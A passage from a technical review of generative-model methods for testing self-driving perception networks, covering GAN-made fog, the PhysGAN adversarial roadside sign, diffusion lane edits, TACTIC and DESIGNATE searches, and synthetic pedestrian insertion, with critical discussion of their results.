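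The steering network's errors could also come from a faint pattern that human judges would miss, rather than from the fog. The generator sets every pixel in the image, and the steering network's gradients guide the generator's training. It could therefore learn to add such a pattern, similar to the pixel noise of earlier attacks, to fog that looks ordinary. The discriminator might detect the pattern, but that isn't guaranteed.

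A tester can look for this by blurring the foggy images slightly and running the model again. Fine noise would mostly disappear, while the fog would look much the same. The tester can also run Comma AI on the fog images made for AutoPilot, and AutoPilot on those made for Comma AI. Fog that hides the road should cause errors in both models, while a pattern tailored to one network is more likely to lose its effect on the other. Neither check is conclusive, because some pixel noise can mislead more than one network.

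### Retraining on the generated fog

Machiraju and Balasubramanian also used the foggy images to retrain the steering models. In the two comparisons they report, the deviation fell from 1.81 to 0.17 radians and from 1.88 to 0.20, a reduction of about 90% each time. DeepTest's retraining of Epoch on filtered fog had given a much smaller improvement.

As in DeepTest, the same method generated the fog for retraining the models and for testing them afterwards. It is therefore unclear from the figures whether a network learned to find the road through fog or only to ignore one generator's artifacts, such as a particular shade of grey or a faint repeated texture.

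A harder test is to train a new generator against the retrained model, since the original generator learned the weaknesses of the model before retraining. If the new generator soon produces fog that again changes the steering by 1.8 radians, retraining has only replaced one weakness with another. If it can cause only small changes, the model has become more robust to this whole family of images.

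Machiraju and Balasubramanian did not measure the models' errors in real fog before or after retraining, so their experiment contains no confirmed failures. The 90% reduction applies only to generated fog.

### One roadside sign for a whole approach

A tester can put a printed object beside a road and film it, which avoids the question of whether a camera could have taken the image. Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, trained a GAN to produce an advertising sign that looks almost the same as the original but misleads the steering model of a passing car. This is difficult because the sign is one fixed picture, but it appears at a different size and angle in each frame from the car's camera.

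To deal with this, PhysGAN works on a short video of the car's whole approach to the sign. The generator produces an altered sign, and the program places it in perspective in each frame. A discriminator compares the altered sign with the original, and the steering model's output is used to measure how far the steering angles have changed over the video. As with the fog, training has to balance resemblance to the original against steering error, but here the generator can change only the sign.

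Kong and colleagues first tried the method on stored video. They used seven scenes of 20 frames each and three steering models: Nvidia's Dave-2 and two Udacity entries, Cg23 and Rambo. For each scene and model, the largest error on any frame was between 10.4° and 21.9°. The original sign never caused an error above 4.5°. Random noise on the sign, an important control, never caused one above 5.8°, so these models didn't go wrong merely because the sign had changed.

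The PhysGAN paper then reports tests with printed signs filmed from a moving car. It compares PhysGAN with RP2, an earlier method that designs its pattern from a single view of the scene. The table gives the largest steering error on any frame.

| Steering model | PhysGAN | RP2 | Random noise | Original sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2 | 13.6° | 6.5° | 1.0° | 1.6° |
| Cg23 | 14.6° | 7.9° | 2.1° | 1.7° |
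| Rambo | 17.6° | 7.5° | 1.2° | 2.5° |

Kong and colleagues report steering errors of up to 21.85° on stored video and 19.17° on the road. The paper's summary describes these as shifts in the average steering angle, but according to its detailed results, both are errors on single frames. The 21.85° error comes from a scene whose root-mean-square error was about 12°. The 19.17° error occurred on the last of 20 frames, when an altered McDonald's sign was at its closest. That sign never moved the steering by more than 2.5° on the first nine frames, and its average error over the approach was 4.8°. An altered Apple sign produced a higher average error of 7.2°. Kong and colleagues observe that the error tends to grow as the sign fills more of the picture, so the car is already close to the sign when the effect is strong.

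The road test was also easier than ordinary traffic. The car drove down a straight lane on a campus at 20 miles per hour, and filming began 70 feet from the sign. Kong and colleagues had trained the Dave-2 model on videos of the same approach with the original sign. The model did not steer the car during the test, and they calculated the errors in the table afterwards from the recordings.

In a further trial, a human driver turned the wheel by roughly the calculated error, holding each turn for one second at 5 miles per hour. With the PhysGAN sign, the car strayed 1.5 metres from its path and reached the kerb after 10 seconds. It strayed 1.09 metres with the RP2 sign and 0.47 metres with the original, and did not reach the kerb in either case. The trial converts steering angles into distances on a real road, but it leaves out any other part of a self-driving system that might detect and correct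 the drift.

PhysGAN has better evidence than the fog generator that its images are valid, because a real camera recorded them and the expected steering on a straight lane is clear. But fog occurs naturally, while a PhysGAN sign exists only if someone with access to the steering model's weights designs and prints one. The errors are evidence of what an attacker could do to these networks, but they have little bearing on how often ordinary advertisements mislead them. The original signs barely affected the steering.

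### Editing lanes with a diffusion model

More recent work of this kind uses diffusion models. CADiffusion (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) edits photographs of roads so that lane detectors make mistakes. *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026) describes three controls on the edit. BLIP, an image-captioning network, and written prompts together specify what the edit should show. A mask limits the edit to one part of the image. ControlNet, an addition to diffusion models that makes them follow a guide image, supplies the edges from the original photograph so that the road keeps its shape.

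These controls address a weakness of the fog generator, which can repaint the whole frame and has no term for the road's geometry. If the lanes stay where they were, a tester can score the detector against the original labels. The mask also makes failures easier to interpret. If a detector stops detecting the left-hand line after an edit to a small patch of tarmac, that edit is probably the cause.

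The labels can still be wrong. CADiffusion edits the lane and its markings, and a line can keep its position while becoming too faint to see. An edge map can also omit a worn line, because worn paint has weak edges, and the diffusion model could then paint over it. One precaution is to draw the labelled lane lines onto the edge map before generating the image, though a person should still check the apparent failures.

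Song, who also led the 2025 survey of generative testing, took CADiffusion and 16 other methods to a long-established carmaker. The review's four authors, two of whom work at Volvo Cars, do not name the company that took part. In a workshop, 21 of the carmaker's staff, including system architects, engineers and testers, heard a summary of each method and discussed whether they could use it.

The staff considered CADiffusion new and valuable, especially for studying how a perception error affects the car's planned path. This matters more as carmakers move to end-to-end systems, in which neural networks handle everything from sensor data to driving decisions. They also liked being able to disturb the camera image alone. A tester could use this to see whether a car that combines cameras with other sensors recovers.

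That favourable reception came from a presentation, not from a trial on the company's own software. The staff were more cautious about SafeMVDrive, which uses diffusion models to generate dangerous traffic as video from several cameras at once. They found it promising, but its many components would take considerable engineering to fit into their existing tools. CADiffusion is simpler to try because it edits one image at a time, but single images give less evidence of how a car would behave over several seconds.

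### How often the worst case happens

All these generators are trained to produce images on which a model does badly. Testers disagree about how useful such images are, because this training also makes them unrepresentative of real roads. Suppose a steering model fails on 90 of 100 images from a fog generator like Machiraju and Balasubramanian's. How often it will fail on real roads depends on how common similar frames are there, which the test doesn't measure. If one real foggy frame in ten resembles those images, the model will fail on about 9% of foggy frames for this reason alone. If one in 10,000 does, it will fail on about 0.009%.

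People who favour worst-case tests can reply that a test doesn't have to estimate a frequency to be useful. The CCTest method, for example, calculates the hardest traffic situations a car could still handle safely, such as a merge that leaves barely enough room to brake. The carmaker's staff valued it highly because differences between systems show up most clearly near the limits of safety. A tester comparing two versions of a steering model might prefer 100 difficult images to 10,000 easy ones that both versions pass.

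An artificial attack can also point to a fault that occurs in ordinary driving. One method in the workshop puts a specially designed pattern on a simulated pedestrian's T-shirt to make a driving system behave unsafely. Drivers are very unlikely to encounter that T-shirt on a road, but the staff found the work highly relevant because they had seen perception systems partly or entirely miss people whose clothes blended into the background.

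The staff were less persuaded by UniAda, which searches for a single pattern of pixel noise that disturbs both steering and acceleration. Song and colleagues report that the staff doubted a camera would record such changes. The T-shirt and the noise are both artificial, but the staff could connect the T-shirt to a fault they already knew. By that standard, the fog generator's images are worth an engineer's time if the failures they cause resemble problems seen in real fog, but that comparison has not yet been made.

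Estimating how often a driving system fails takes a different kind of method. One in the review, by Ji and colleagues, learns from recorded traffic how common various car-following situations are, then estimates the system's failure rate in them. Failures are too rare to count directly, so the method estimates their probability in stages. If 10% of situations are somewhat risky, 10% of those are very risky, and 10% of the very risky ones end in failure, the overall probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Each stage needs far fewer simulations than estimating a one-in-1,000 probability directly.

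The carmaker's staff already used similar techniques, but their main reservation was that these techniques struggle when a situation has many variables. A few numbers, such as speeds and gaps, can describe one car following another, but a colour image of 640 × 480 pixels contains 921,600 numbers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common each possible foggy image is, and a GAN doesn't provide one because it produces images without calculating their probability.

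A partial solution is to search among conditions whose frequency testers can measure. OSG, another method in the review, uses a probabilistic model of real traffic to score situations for danger and naturalness, and lets the tester choose the level of risk. A fog generator could work similarly if it took visibility in metres as an input. The tester could then use weather records to find how often visibility falls to 50 metres on a given road. The tester would still have to show that the generated fog looks like real fog at that visibility and affects the camera in the same way.

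## Searching for the conditions that cause most errors: TACTIC and DESIGNATE

A tester can also leave the generator as it is and search for inputs that make it produce difficult images. The search program runs the driving model many times and keeps the inputs that score best. Unlike the fog generator's training, it doesn't have to trace errors back through the driving model. TACTIC searches this way for kinds of weather, and DESIGNATE for places in a simulated city.

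### One style code for a whole drive

Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, present TACTIC as a search for the versions of rain, snow or night in which a steering model makes the most errors. TACTIC uses MUNIT to keep the content code cᵢ (the layout) of every frame i in a recorded drive and combine it with one fixed style code s (the look):

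new frame i = G(cᵢ, s)

G is the generator for the chosen weather. The whole drive then appears under one condition, such as heavy rain and a dark sky. A different style code might turn it into drizzle on a bright afternoon. DeepRoad could make only one rainy version of each frame.

Testing a condition on a whole drive also reduces the risk of attributing a one-off error to it. A model may steer wrongly on one frame because of an odd shadow, but if it steers wrongly on most of a drive's 5,614 frames, the condition is the more likely cause.

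The search itself is a basic evolution strategy:

1. The program draws a random style code, translates the whole drive with it and calculates a score.
2. It alters the code at random and scores the new version.
3. It keeps whichever code has the higher score.
4. It repeats the last two steps until 100 changes in a row bring no improvement.

Li and colleagues ran the search until they had four codes for each kind of weather, because further codes barely increased the test's coverage of the network. Finding one code took about 15 hours.

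### What TACTIC's score rewards

The score of a style code s has two parts, which Li and colleagues weighted equally:

F(s) = C(s) + D(s) / (D(s) + 1)

D(s) is the average change in steering angle over the drive. C(s) measures neuron coverage and is meant to keep the search from finding the same error repeatedly. One version, neuron boundary coverage, uses the range of values that each neuron took on the training images. Each neuron has one region above that range and one below it, and C(s) is the fraction of the previously unreached regions that the new images reach. For example, a network of 1,000 neurons has 2,000 regions. If 1,800 are still unreached and the images from a style code reach 90 of them, C(s) is 0.05. Another version divides each neuron's training range into 1,000 sections and counts those instead.

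The fraction D/(D + 1) keeps the steering part between 0 and 1, but it also shrinks the differences between large errors. If D is in degrees, raising the average error from 10° to 40° adds only 0.07 to the score, as much as reaching 7% of the remaining regions. In radians, the same increase would add 0.26. How much the score favors large errors over varied ones therefore depends on the unit.

### Errors in five conditions

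Li and colleagues tested Chauffeur, which DeepRoad had also tested, and two versions of Nvidia's Dave-2 network, Dave-orig and Dave-dropout. The Dave models steer from a single frame, so flicker between translated frames can't affect them as it may have affected Autumn. For each model, the target conditions were night, sunshine, rain, snow by day and snow at night, and the example images came from YouTube.

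The table gives the number of frames on which Dave-orig's angle changed by more than 10° or 40°, out of 22,456 (four style codes applied to 5,614 frames). The figures are averages over ten runs of the version guided by boundary coverage. "Random codes" means four style codes drawn without any search. "Random search" uses TACTIC's score to choose among random codes but doesn't evolve them.

| Condition | Random codes, over 10° | Random search, over 10° | TACTIC, over 10° | Random codes, over 40° | Random search, over 40° | TACTIC, over 40° |
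|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 2,971 | 15,833 | 18,675 | 2 | 9 | 4,304 |
| Sunshine | 1,301 | 1,451 | 2,630 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain | 1,485 | 3,634 | 9,795 | 0 | 0 | 688 |
| Snow by day | 3,605 | 9,730 | 13,451 | 1 | 14 | 210 |
| Snow at night | 7,323 | 19,342 | 20,879 | 73 | 4,967 | 12,075 |

TACTIC's codes for snow at night changed the steering by more than 10° on 93% of frames, against 33% for random codes. Li and colleagues report consistent results for the other two models. TACTIC also caused more errors than DeepRoad, which they retrained on the same images. On one night-time version of the drive, TACTIC caused 4,885 steering changes above 10° and DeepRoad caused 613. Some advantage was inevitable because TACTIC, unlike DeepRoad, selects its images for the errors they cause.

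The sunshine row can serve as a control because the original frames are already sunny and the translation hardly changes the weather. Random sunny codes still moved the steering by more than 10° on 5.8% of frames, and random rainy codes did so on 6.6%. Most of the errors under random rain may therefore come from the translation, or from the light and camera of the YouTube footage, rather than from the rain. TACTIC's rainy codes caused errors on 44% of frames, far more than the random codes.

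To assess realism, Li and colleagues surveyed 34 people, 12 from industry and 22 students. Each person saw 80 pairs of images, 20 for each of four methods, and said whether the real or the artificial image in each pair looked more realistic. In about 44% of TACTIC's pairs and 41% of DeepRoad's, people could not tell the artificial scene from the real one. They judged the real image more realistic in 94% of pairs with DeepTest's filtered images and 86% of pairs with images from PreScan, a driving simulator.

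People also named the weather in each artificial image, and they did better with the two GAN methods. But they did not judge whether the road still bent the same way, which the expected steering angle depends on. The percentages also combine all the conditions, so they don't show whether the images of snow at night, which caused the most errors, looked as real as the rest.

### One test through DESIGNATE's loop

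TACTIC can change the weather in a recorded drive but can't move the camera or put a parked car round the corner. DESIGNATE gets new scenes from a simulator and uses a GAN to make them look real. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, which later became a journal article, tested it on DeepLabV3, a segmentation model (the paper also refers to the design as DeepLabV3+). One test goes as follows:

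1. The search chooses a position and heading for the car in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft.
2. AirSim renders the view from the car, along with the scene's segmentation map.
3. The GAN, pix2pixHD, turns the map into a realistic street. It never uses the rendered picture. Attaoui and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes, a set of labelled photographs from European cities, most of them German.
4. DeepLabV3 labels the generated street, and the program compares its labels with AirSim's map.
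5. The program measures how much the image differs from those already in an archive of useful tests.
6. The search uses both results to choose the next positions and headings.

The simulator's map supplies the expected answer, so the tester doesn't have to assume that the model was right on an original image. The score in step 4 is the IoU for car pixels, and the search looks for low scores. If the cars cover 10,000 pixels, and the model finds 7,000 of them but also labels 1,000 road pixels as car, the score is 7,000/11,000, or 0.64.

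In step 5, ResNet50, a network trained to recognise objects, converts each image to a list of features. The search also tries to minimise 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between the image's features and those of the nearest image in the archive. Attaoui and colleagues chose features over pixels because turning the car slightly changes almost every pixel without changing what is in the scene.

The search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several goals. It favours candidates that no other candidate beats on both goals. Suppose image A has a car score of 0.1 and a distance of 20, B has 0.3 and 25, and C has 0.4 and 19. A and B are both worth keeping because A has the lower score and B is more novel. C is worse than B on both goals. The program then mixes and alters the settings of the better candidates. Each run had 100 generations of 12 candidates, or about 1,200 images.

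An image enters the archive if it is far enough from every image already there. Otherwise, it can only replace the archived image it is too close to, and only if the model does worse on the new image. The published distance threshold is 18, supposedly the median distance between pairs of 1,000 random images. But the random images in the results have a median distance of about 11, and the archived ones about 15. At least one of these figures must be wrong or on a different scale, so the exact distances deserve little weight.

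### Harder streets and better retraining

Attaoui and colleagues compared DESIGNATE with random positions, TACTIC and DeepJanus. DeepJanus looks for pairs of nearly identical scenes where the model handles one correctly and the other wrongly. They also removed parts of DESIGNATE to see what each contributed. They added up to 900 test images from each method to the original training set, retrained the model and tested it on real photographs.

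They repeated the study for Mars, where rovers use segmentation to tell rock from sand. They built their own simulator and trained pix2pixHD on AI4MARS, a set of labelled rover photographs. The table gives median scores, measured as IoU for cars in the city and as mean IoU over all classes on Mars. A lower score on generated tests means the tests are harder, while a higher score on real photographs means the model is better.

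| Source of images | City, generated tests | City, real photographs after retraining | Mars, generated tests | Mars, real photographs after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| DESIGNATE without the novelty goal | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Random positions with the GAN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
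| DeepJanus | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| DeepJanus with the GAN | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| TACTIC | 0.82 | 0.84 | not tested | not tested |
| Original training set only, trained for longer | no tests | 0.84 | no tests | 0.47 |

Before retraining, the model's median score on real photographs was 0.82 in the city and 0.44 on Mars. DESIGNATE's city images were harder than the random ones, but the two sets' scores overlapped heavily. When one image was drawn at random from each set, the DESIGNATE image scored lower about 61% of the time. The sets differed more in their worst cases, and the model labeled no car pixels correctly on at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images.

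The best evidence for diversity as a search goal comes from comparing DESIGNATE with a version that lacks this goal. That version found harder city streets, with a median of 0.67, but they resembled each other more. Retraining on them raised the score on real photographs only to 0.86, while retraining on DESIGNATE's images raised it to 0.90. A version that measured diversity by comparing pixels reached 0.85.

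DESIGNATE's measure of variety also seems a better choice than TACTIC's neuron coverage. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (Attaoui and Pastore, 2025) cites several studies in which neuron activations were of limited use for finding failures or for retraining.

The city result is stronger than the retraining results for DeepTest and the fog generator because Attaoui and colleagues measured the improvement on 500 real photographs. The gain was largest on difficult photographs. The score that 95% of photographs exceed rose from zero to 0.34. But both the GAN and the photographs came from Cityscapes, so it is unknown whether the model would also improve in a city such as Mumbai.

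Attaoui and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that their images are realistic, since training on unrealistic images should help little. The table only partly supports this, because DeepJanus came second in the city with plain simulator images, and adding the GAN made its result slightly worse.

In the Mars tests, the generated images were easier for the model than real ones. Its median score was 0.64 on random generated scenes and 0.44 on real photographs. Even the scenes that DESIGNATE selected as hard, with a median of 0.49, were no harder than real rover photographs. Retraining also helped less. The median rose by 0.09, but the average rose by only 0.04 because the model got worse on the photographs it had handled best.

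DESIGNATE needs a simulator that produces the right labels, and many don't. Attaoui and Pastore (2025) replaced the label-based score with checks on the model's behaviour. The most successful check mirrors an image and tests whether the model's labels are mirrored too. They also replaced pix2pixHD with CycleGAN, which can work from the rendered picture. In the Mars tests, the mirror check found failures of similar severity and improved the retrained model as much as DESIGNATE had. The check can't detect an error when the model overlooks the same rock in both images.

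### When the search breaks the generator

A search for errors doesn't separate weaknesses in the driving model from weaknesses in the generator. MUNIT draws style codes from a bell curve, so its training covers codes near the centre far better than codes at the edges. Repeated random changes can move a code far from the centre, where the generator may smear the road or lose the lane lines. The steering angle then changes, and TACTIC's score, which doesn't penalise broken images, goes up. Coverage can go up as well, because a garbled image is likely to push neurons outside their usual range.

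The counts for Dave-orig don't rule this out. Random search presumably draws its codes from the usual bell curve, so it should rarely leave the region where the generator is well trained. At night it found 9 changes above 40°, while TACTIC's evolving codes produced 4,304. TACTIC may have found a rare kind of night that causes the model to make errors, or codes on which the generator fails. A tester could measure how far TACTIC's codes lie from the centre of the bell curve and look at the images they produce.

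When Attaoui and colleagues ran TACTIC on 220 Cityscapes photographs, its image generator clearly failed in some conditions. The sunny, night and snow-at-night images looked realistic, and the model's average score for labelling cars in them was about 0.8. The average fell to 0.1 in rain and daytime snow, but these low scores were false alarms because the generator had removed the cars from the images.

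TACTIC was built to test steering, for which a missing car matters much less. If Attaoui and colleagues used translators trained on Udacity's highway footage, that may also explain the breakdown, because the streets in Cityscapes look very different.

These false alarms can change which method appears better. Attaoui and colleagues give TACTIC an average score of 0.81 over 1,100 images, but that average seems to leave out the images without cars. With all five conditions included, it would be about 0.52, slightly lower than DESIGNATE's 0.54, which would make TACTIC look more effective. The same images may have spoiled TACTIC's retraining result. If the 900 training images came from all 1,100, at least 240 of them had labels for cars that weren't there.

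DESIGNATE has explicit safeguards. The program gives an image the worst possible score, so that the search avoids it, in any of these cases:

- The scene contains no car, or cars fill at least 40% of it, as when the camera faces the door of a parked car.
- The simulated car is off the road. Attaoui and colleagues mapped the lanes by hand to check this.
- The model's car score on the GAN's image is more than 0.1 below its score on the simulator's picture of the same scene.

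The rule about the two scores checks the GAN. DeepLabV3 was trained on real photographs, so it should normally do better on the realistic version. If it does much worse, the GAN has probably left out a car. Attaoui and colleagues chose the limit of 0.1 after looking at 1,000 pairs of images. For the Mars images, they used only a limit on the amount of sky, because they saw no cases where the GAN's image was less realistic than the simulator's.

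The GAN check discards a failure if the model does well on a clean simulator picture but fails on the same scene with realistic glare and texture, although this may be the kind of failure the tester wants to find. The check also misses GAN errors when the model scores badly on both images. Attaoui and colleagues noticed with DeepJanus that the GAN tends to erase distant cars. Suppose the only car in a scene covers 200 pixels. The model may miss it in the simulator's picture, and the GAN may leave it out of the realistic version. Both scores are then zero, so the image passes the check and counts as a total failure of the model. The rule that a scene must contain a car doesn't prevent this, because it sets no minimum size for the car.

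Such scenes could account for some of the quarter of DESIGNATE's images that scored zero. Another result also casts doubt on those zero scores. Under the GAN check, an image can score zero only if the model scored at most 0.1 on the simulator's picture. The version without the GAN searched directly for simulator pictures with low scores, yet about 95% of its images scored above 0.21. It is unclear why it found so few low-scoring pictures.

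A simpler safeguard is to keep the generator's inputs close to those it met in training. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls a latent code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 1 the code stays the same, and at ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. In a search for handwritten digits that fool a classifier, people judged 11 of 25 images valid without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, but variety fell by about a fifth. The same formula would be easy to apply to TACTIC's style codes, though it might remove the rare weather that TACTIC is meant to find.

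### Searching a diffusion model's latent space

Researchers have since tried similar searches with diffusion models, which start from a grid of random noise. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues introduced a genetic search later known as GIFTbench. It combines parts of these grids and alters them until an image classifier makes a mistake. To avoid unrealistic images, it keeps every number in the grid within the range seen in training. This is a weak limit, because the combination of numbers can be extremely unlikely even when each one is within range.

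In *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation*, Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) extended GIFTbench to driving. They used a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to road scenes, with segmentation maps to control the layout, and tested the object detector YOLOv8. On average, GIFTbench changed the predicted class for 72% of the detections they measured. But they found that it mostly degraded the images until the detector became unreliable, much as a GAN search can end up producing broken images.

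Their own method, HyNeA, generates a street image and then trains a small added network for that one image, rather than searching the noise. The training uses the detector's gradients to suppress a chosen class, such as car, and a penalty on pixel changes keeps the result close to the original image. In this respect HyNeA is closer to the fog generator than to TACTIC, except that it trains a new network for every test.

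| Driving tests on YOLOv8 | HyNeA | GIFTbench |
|---|---|---|
| Detections with a changed class | 100% | 72% |
| Structural similarity to the original image (1 = identical) | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Average runs of the detector per test | 6 | 232 |
| Average time per test | 113 seconds | 175 seconds |

These figures come from 50 driving tests per method. HyNeA runs the detector far fewer times, but it needs access to the detector's weights, and because it uses gradients, it could produce something like pixel noise. Weissl and colleagues asked people to judge realism and labels only for pictures of everyday objects and animals. People agreed that the original object was still there in 79% of HyNeA's pictures and 46% of GIFTbench's. If HyNeA did equally well on streets, about a fifth of its failures could still be false alarms.

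*AUTHENTICATION* (2025) uses a diffusion model to repaint everything around a car, guided by the detector's loss, until the detector tends to fail. The car's own pixels stay the same, so the expected answer is relatively reliable.

### Conditions a tester can name

Testers can act on a failure more easily if they know what caused it. TACTIC's result is a style code, a list of numbers that Li and colleagues acknowledge may mix the light, the amount of rain, the clouds and much else. A tester can describe the images as "dark with wet reflections" but can't tell whether the darkness or the reflections caused the errors. Testers also can't look up in weather records how often a style code occurs.

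DESIGNATE's settings have plain meanings. A tester can return to the same position in AirSim, turn the car by five degrees and see whether the failure persists. But a position and a heading don't explain a failure either, so someone still has to look at the scene and notice, for example, that a van hides half of the car behind it. These settings also cover only a small part of what varies on a road. The search can't specify rain or dusk, because pix2pixHD receives only the map of classes and generates the light and colours itself.

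The two kinds of search could work together, with a simulator supplying the layout and a weather translator with named settings supplying the conditions.

*SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts. The user writes a tree of them, such as the vehicle in front, its type and its colour, along with a rule for the driving model. One rule was that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A diffusion model takes real photographs on which the driving model obeys the rule and changes one concept at a time. A visual question-answering model then looks for features that the failures have in common, and the next round explores those features in more detail.

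In that case, changing only the colour of the vehicle in front caused failures, and blue, green and teal did so consistently. The analysis identified teal, which wasn't in the user's tree. Trucks caused the most failures of any vehicle type. An engineer can follow up on such a result by photographing real blue and teal cars at the same distance and running the model on the photos.

The names are only as reliable as the edits. SeFaR assumes that changing a concept leaves the rule's conditions intact, but a truck painted in place of a small car may look closer or further away. If it appears to be 15 metres ahead, the rule no longer applies, and accelerating is not an error.

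## How pedestrians are generated inside a street image

TACTIC and DESIGNATE can darken a street or move the camera next to a parked van, but neither can add a child running out from behind it. To do that, a program has to draw a new person into the image and record the person's exact position. Three systems built between 2017 and 2020 did this using GANs or part of one. Their developers used the images mainly to train pedestrian detectors, which requires less of an image than testing does.

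### What a believable insertion must get right

Adding a road user to a photograph is harder than removing one, because removal only requires filling the gap with plausible road. According to *TrafficImag*, a benchmark for edited traffic scenes (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an added road user needs the right location, heading, scale and lighting, contact with the ground, and correct overlap with other objects.

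Location and scale depend on each other. If the road is flat and the camera is level, a simple rule gives a person's height in pixels:

height in the image = (person's height / camera's height) × distance of the feet below the horizon

Suppose the camera is 1.25 metres above the road and the person is 1.75 metres tall, a ratio of 1.4. If the person's feet are 100 pixels below the horizon, the person should be 140 pixels high. If the feet are 50 pixels below it, the person is further away and should be 70 pixels high. A figure 140 pixels high there would look 3.5 metres tall, or like a nearer person floating above the road.

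The light on the person has to match the scene, and the person needs a shadow that starts at the feet. A program that changes only the pixels inside the person's outline can't draw that shadow, because it falls on the road. The program also needs depth information to handle occlusion. If the person stands behind a parked car, the program should draw only the part above the bonnet, and the label should describe that same part.

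The edges matter because a detector may react to them instead of to the person. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, which looks for objects named in a text prompt, detected generated objects relatively easily. To find out why, the study also inserted plain white and grey ovals. A detector that marks an oval as an object is probably reacting to its sharp edge, since the oval has little else to detect.

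### Choosing convincing scenes from a game engine

Huang and Ramanan (2017), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, wanted to train a detector to find people in dangerous situations. They searched the web for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "traffic violation", added some images from an existing collection, and drew bounding boxes by hand. Their dataset, Precarious Pedestrians, contains 951 photographs, including children running in the road, people tripping, reckless motorcyclists and people looking at their phones as they cross. They used half of the images for training and the rest for testing.

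Five hundred images are few for training a neural network, so Huang and Ramanan made more with the game engine Unity. Each scene had four to eight figures, chosen from 20 models of men, women, cyclists and a skateboarder, in front of a flat background photograph. The program set the poses, positions and lighting at random. It limited the overlap between figures to 20% and kept them in view, but neither rule ensured that they stood on the road in the photograph.

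Most random scenes look wrong, so Huang and Ramanan borrowed the discriminator from GANs to pick the best:

1. They trained a discriminator to tell the 500 real photographs from 1,000 random rendered scenes.
2. They rendered 8,000 new scenes.
3. They kept the scenes that the discriminator rated most likely to be real, and called them adversarial imposters.

Unity stays the same and only the choice of scenes changes, whereas a normal GAN updates its generator. Huang and Ramanan considered repeating the procedure but found one round worked well. The method is therefore closer to a filter than to a full GAN. It also evaluates the whole picture, so a scene may pass because its background and colours resemble the real photographs, even if a figure is badly placed.

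The table shows how often detectors trained in different ways missed people in the real test photographs when they averaged one false detection per ten images.

| Training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Random rendered scenes only | 83.5% |
| Real photographs only | 72.4% |
| Random rendered scenes, then real photographs | 48.5% |
| Random rendered scenes, then real photographs mixed with imposters | 46.0% |
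| The same, then real photographs again | 42.5% |

The random scenes cut the miss rate by 24 percentage points. The imposters and the extra round of training on real photographs together cut it by another 6, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that the extra round would have achieved without the imposters.

Huang and Ramanan also varied the number of imposters. The detector did best with about 500, roughly the number of real training photographs, and they suggest that an even balance of real and rendered images helped. They estimated that only about 2.5% of rendered scenes make reasonable imposters, which would be 200 of the 8,000. If so, more than half of the roughly 500 imposters in the best training set fell short of that standard.

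### Filling a box of noise: PS-GAN

In *Pedestrian-Synthesis-GAN* (PS-GAN), Ouyang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) trained a GAN to generate people directly in photographs. PS-GAN works on 256 × 256 pixel crops of Cityscapes street images. During training, a box of random noise covers a real pedestrian, and the generator has to replace the noise with a person. A user can then place a noise box on an empty street, and the box's position serves as the label for the new pedestrian.

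PS-GAN has two discriminators. One receives only the contents of the box and classifies whether they show a real person. The other checks the whole crop in patches of 70 × 70 pixels, so it can detect a kerb that stops at the edge of the box. Another loss term penalises the average difference between the generator's output and the original photograph. On the same task, Pix2Pix, an earlier GAN with a single discriminator, mostly produced murky shapes, while PS-GAN produced people with clear outlines and visible legs.

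During training, the noise covers the pedestrian's box, but a long shadow extends beyond it and stays in the picture. Training therefore does little to teach the generator to draw shadows outside the box, and an empty street has no existing shadow to go with the new pedestrian. The label can also be wrong, because the generated pedestrian may not fill the box exactly.

Ouyang and colleagues added pedestrians generated by PS-GAN to the training images of an object detector, Faster R-CNN, and tested the detector on 500 real images. The table gives the detector's average precision for pedestrians, with the number of added pedestrians in brackets.

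| Real training images | No added people | Fewest added | More added | Most added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 47.1% | 47.4% (500) | 48.8% (1,000) | 48.1% (2,000) |
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 54.4% (2,000) | 56.2% (4,000) | 56.0% (5,000) |
| 1,826 | 60.1% | 61.0% (3,000) | 61.8% (5,000) | 61.6% (8,000) |

The gains are modest, and in each row the detector did slightly worse with the largest number of added pedestrians than with the middle number. Adding pedestrians generated by Pix2Pix usually made the detector worse. With 8,000 of them, its average precision fell from 60.1% to 58.4%, so image quality matters for training, at least up to a point.

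In a second experiment, most of the improvement came from the generated people rather than the new scenery. Ouyang and colleagues tested the detector on a different dataset, recorded for cyclist research, and it scored 43.8%. Adding 650 of that dataset's empty streets to the training images raised the score to 44.1%, while adding 650 streets with PS-GAN people raised it to 46.4%.

PS-GAN gives its user little control. It can't generate very small or very large people, and it has no rule against placing them somewhere implausible, such as in a tree. The user also can't choose the pose, so a tester can't request a child crouching to pick up a ball.

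### DummyNet's separate controls

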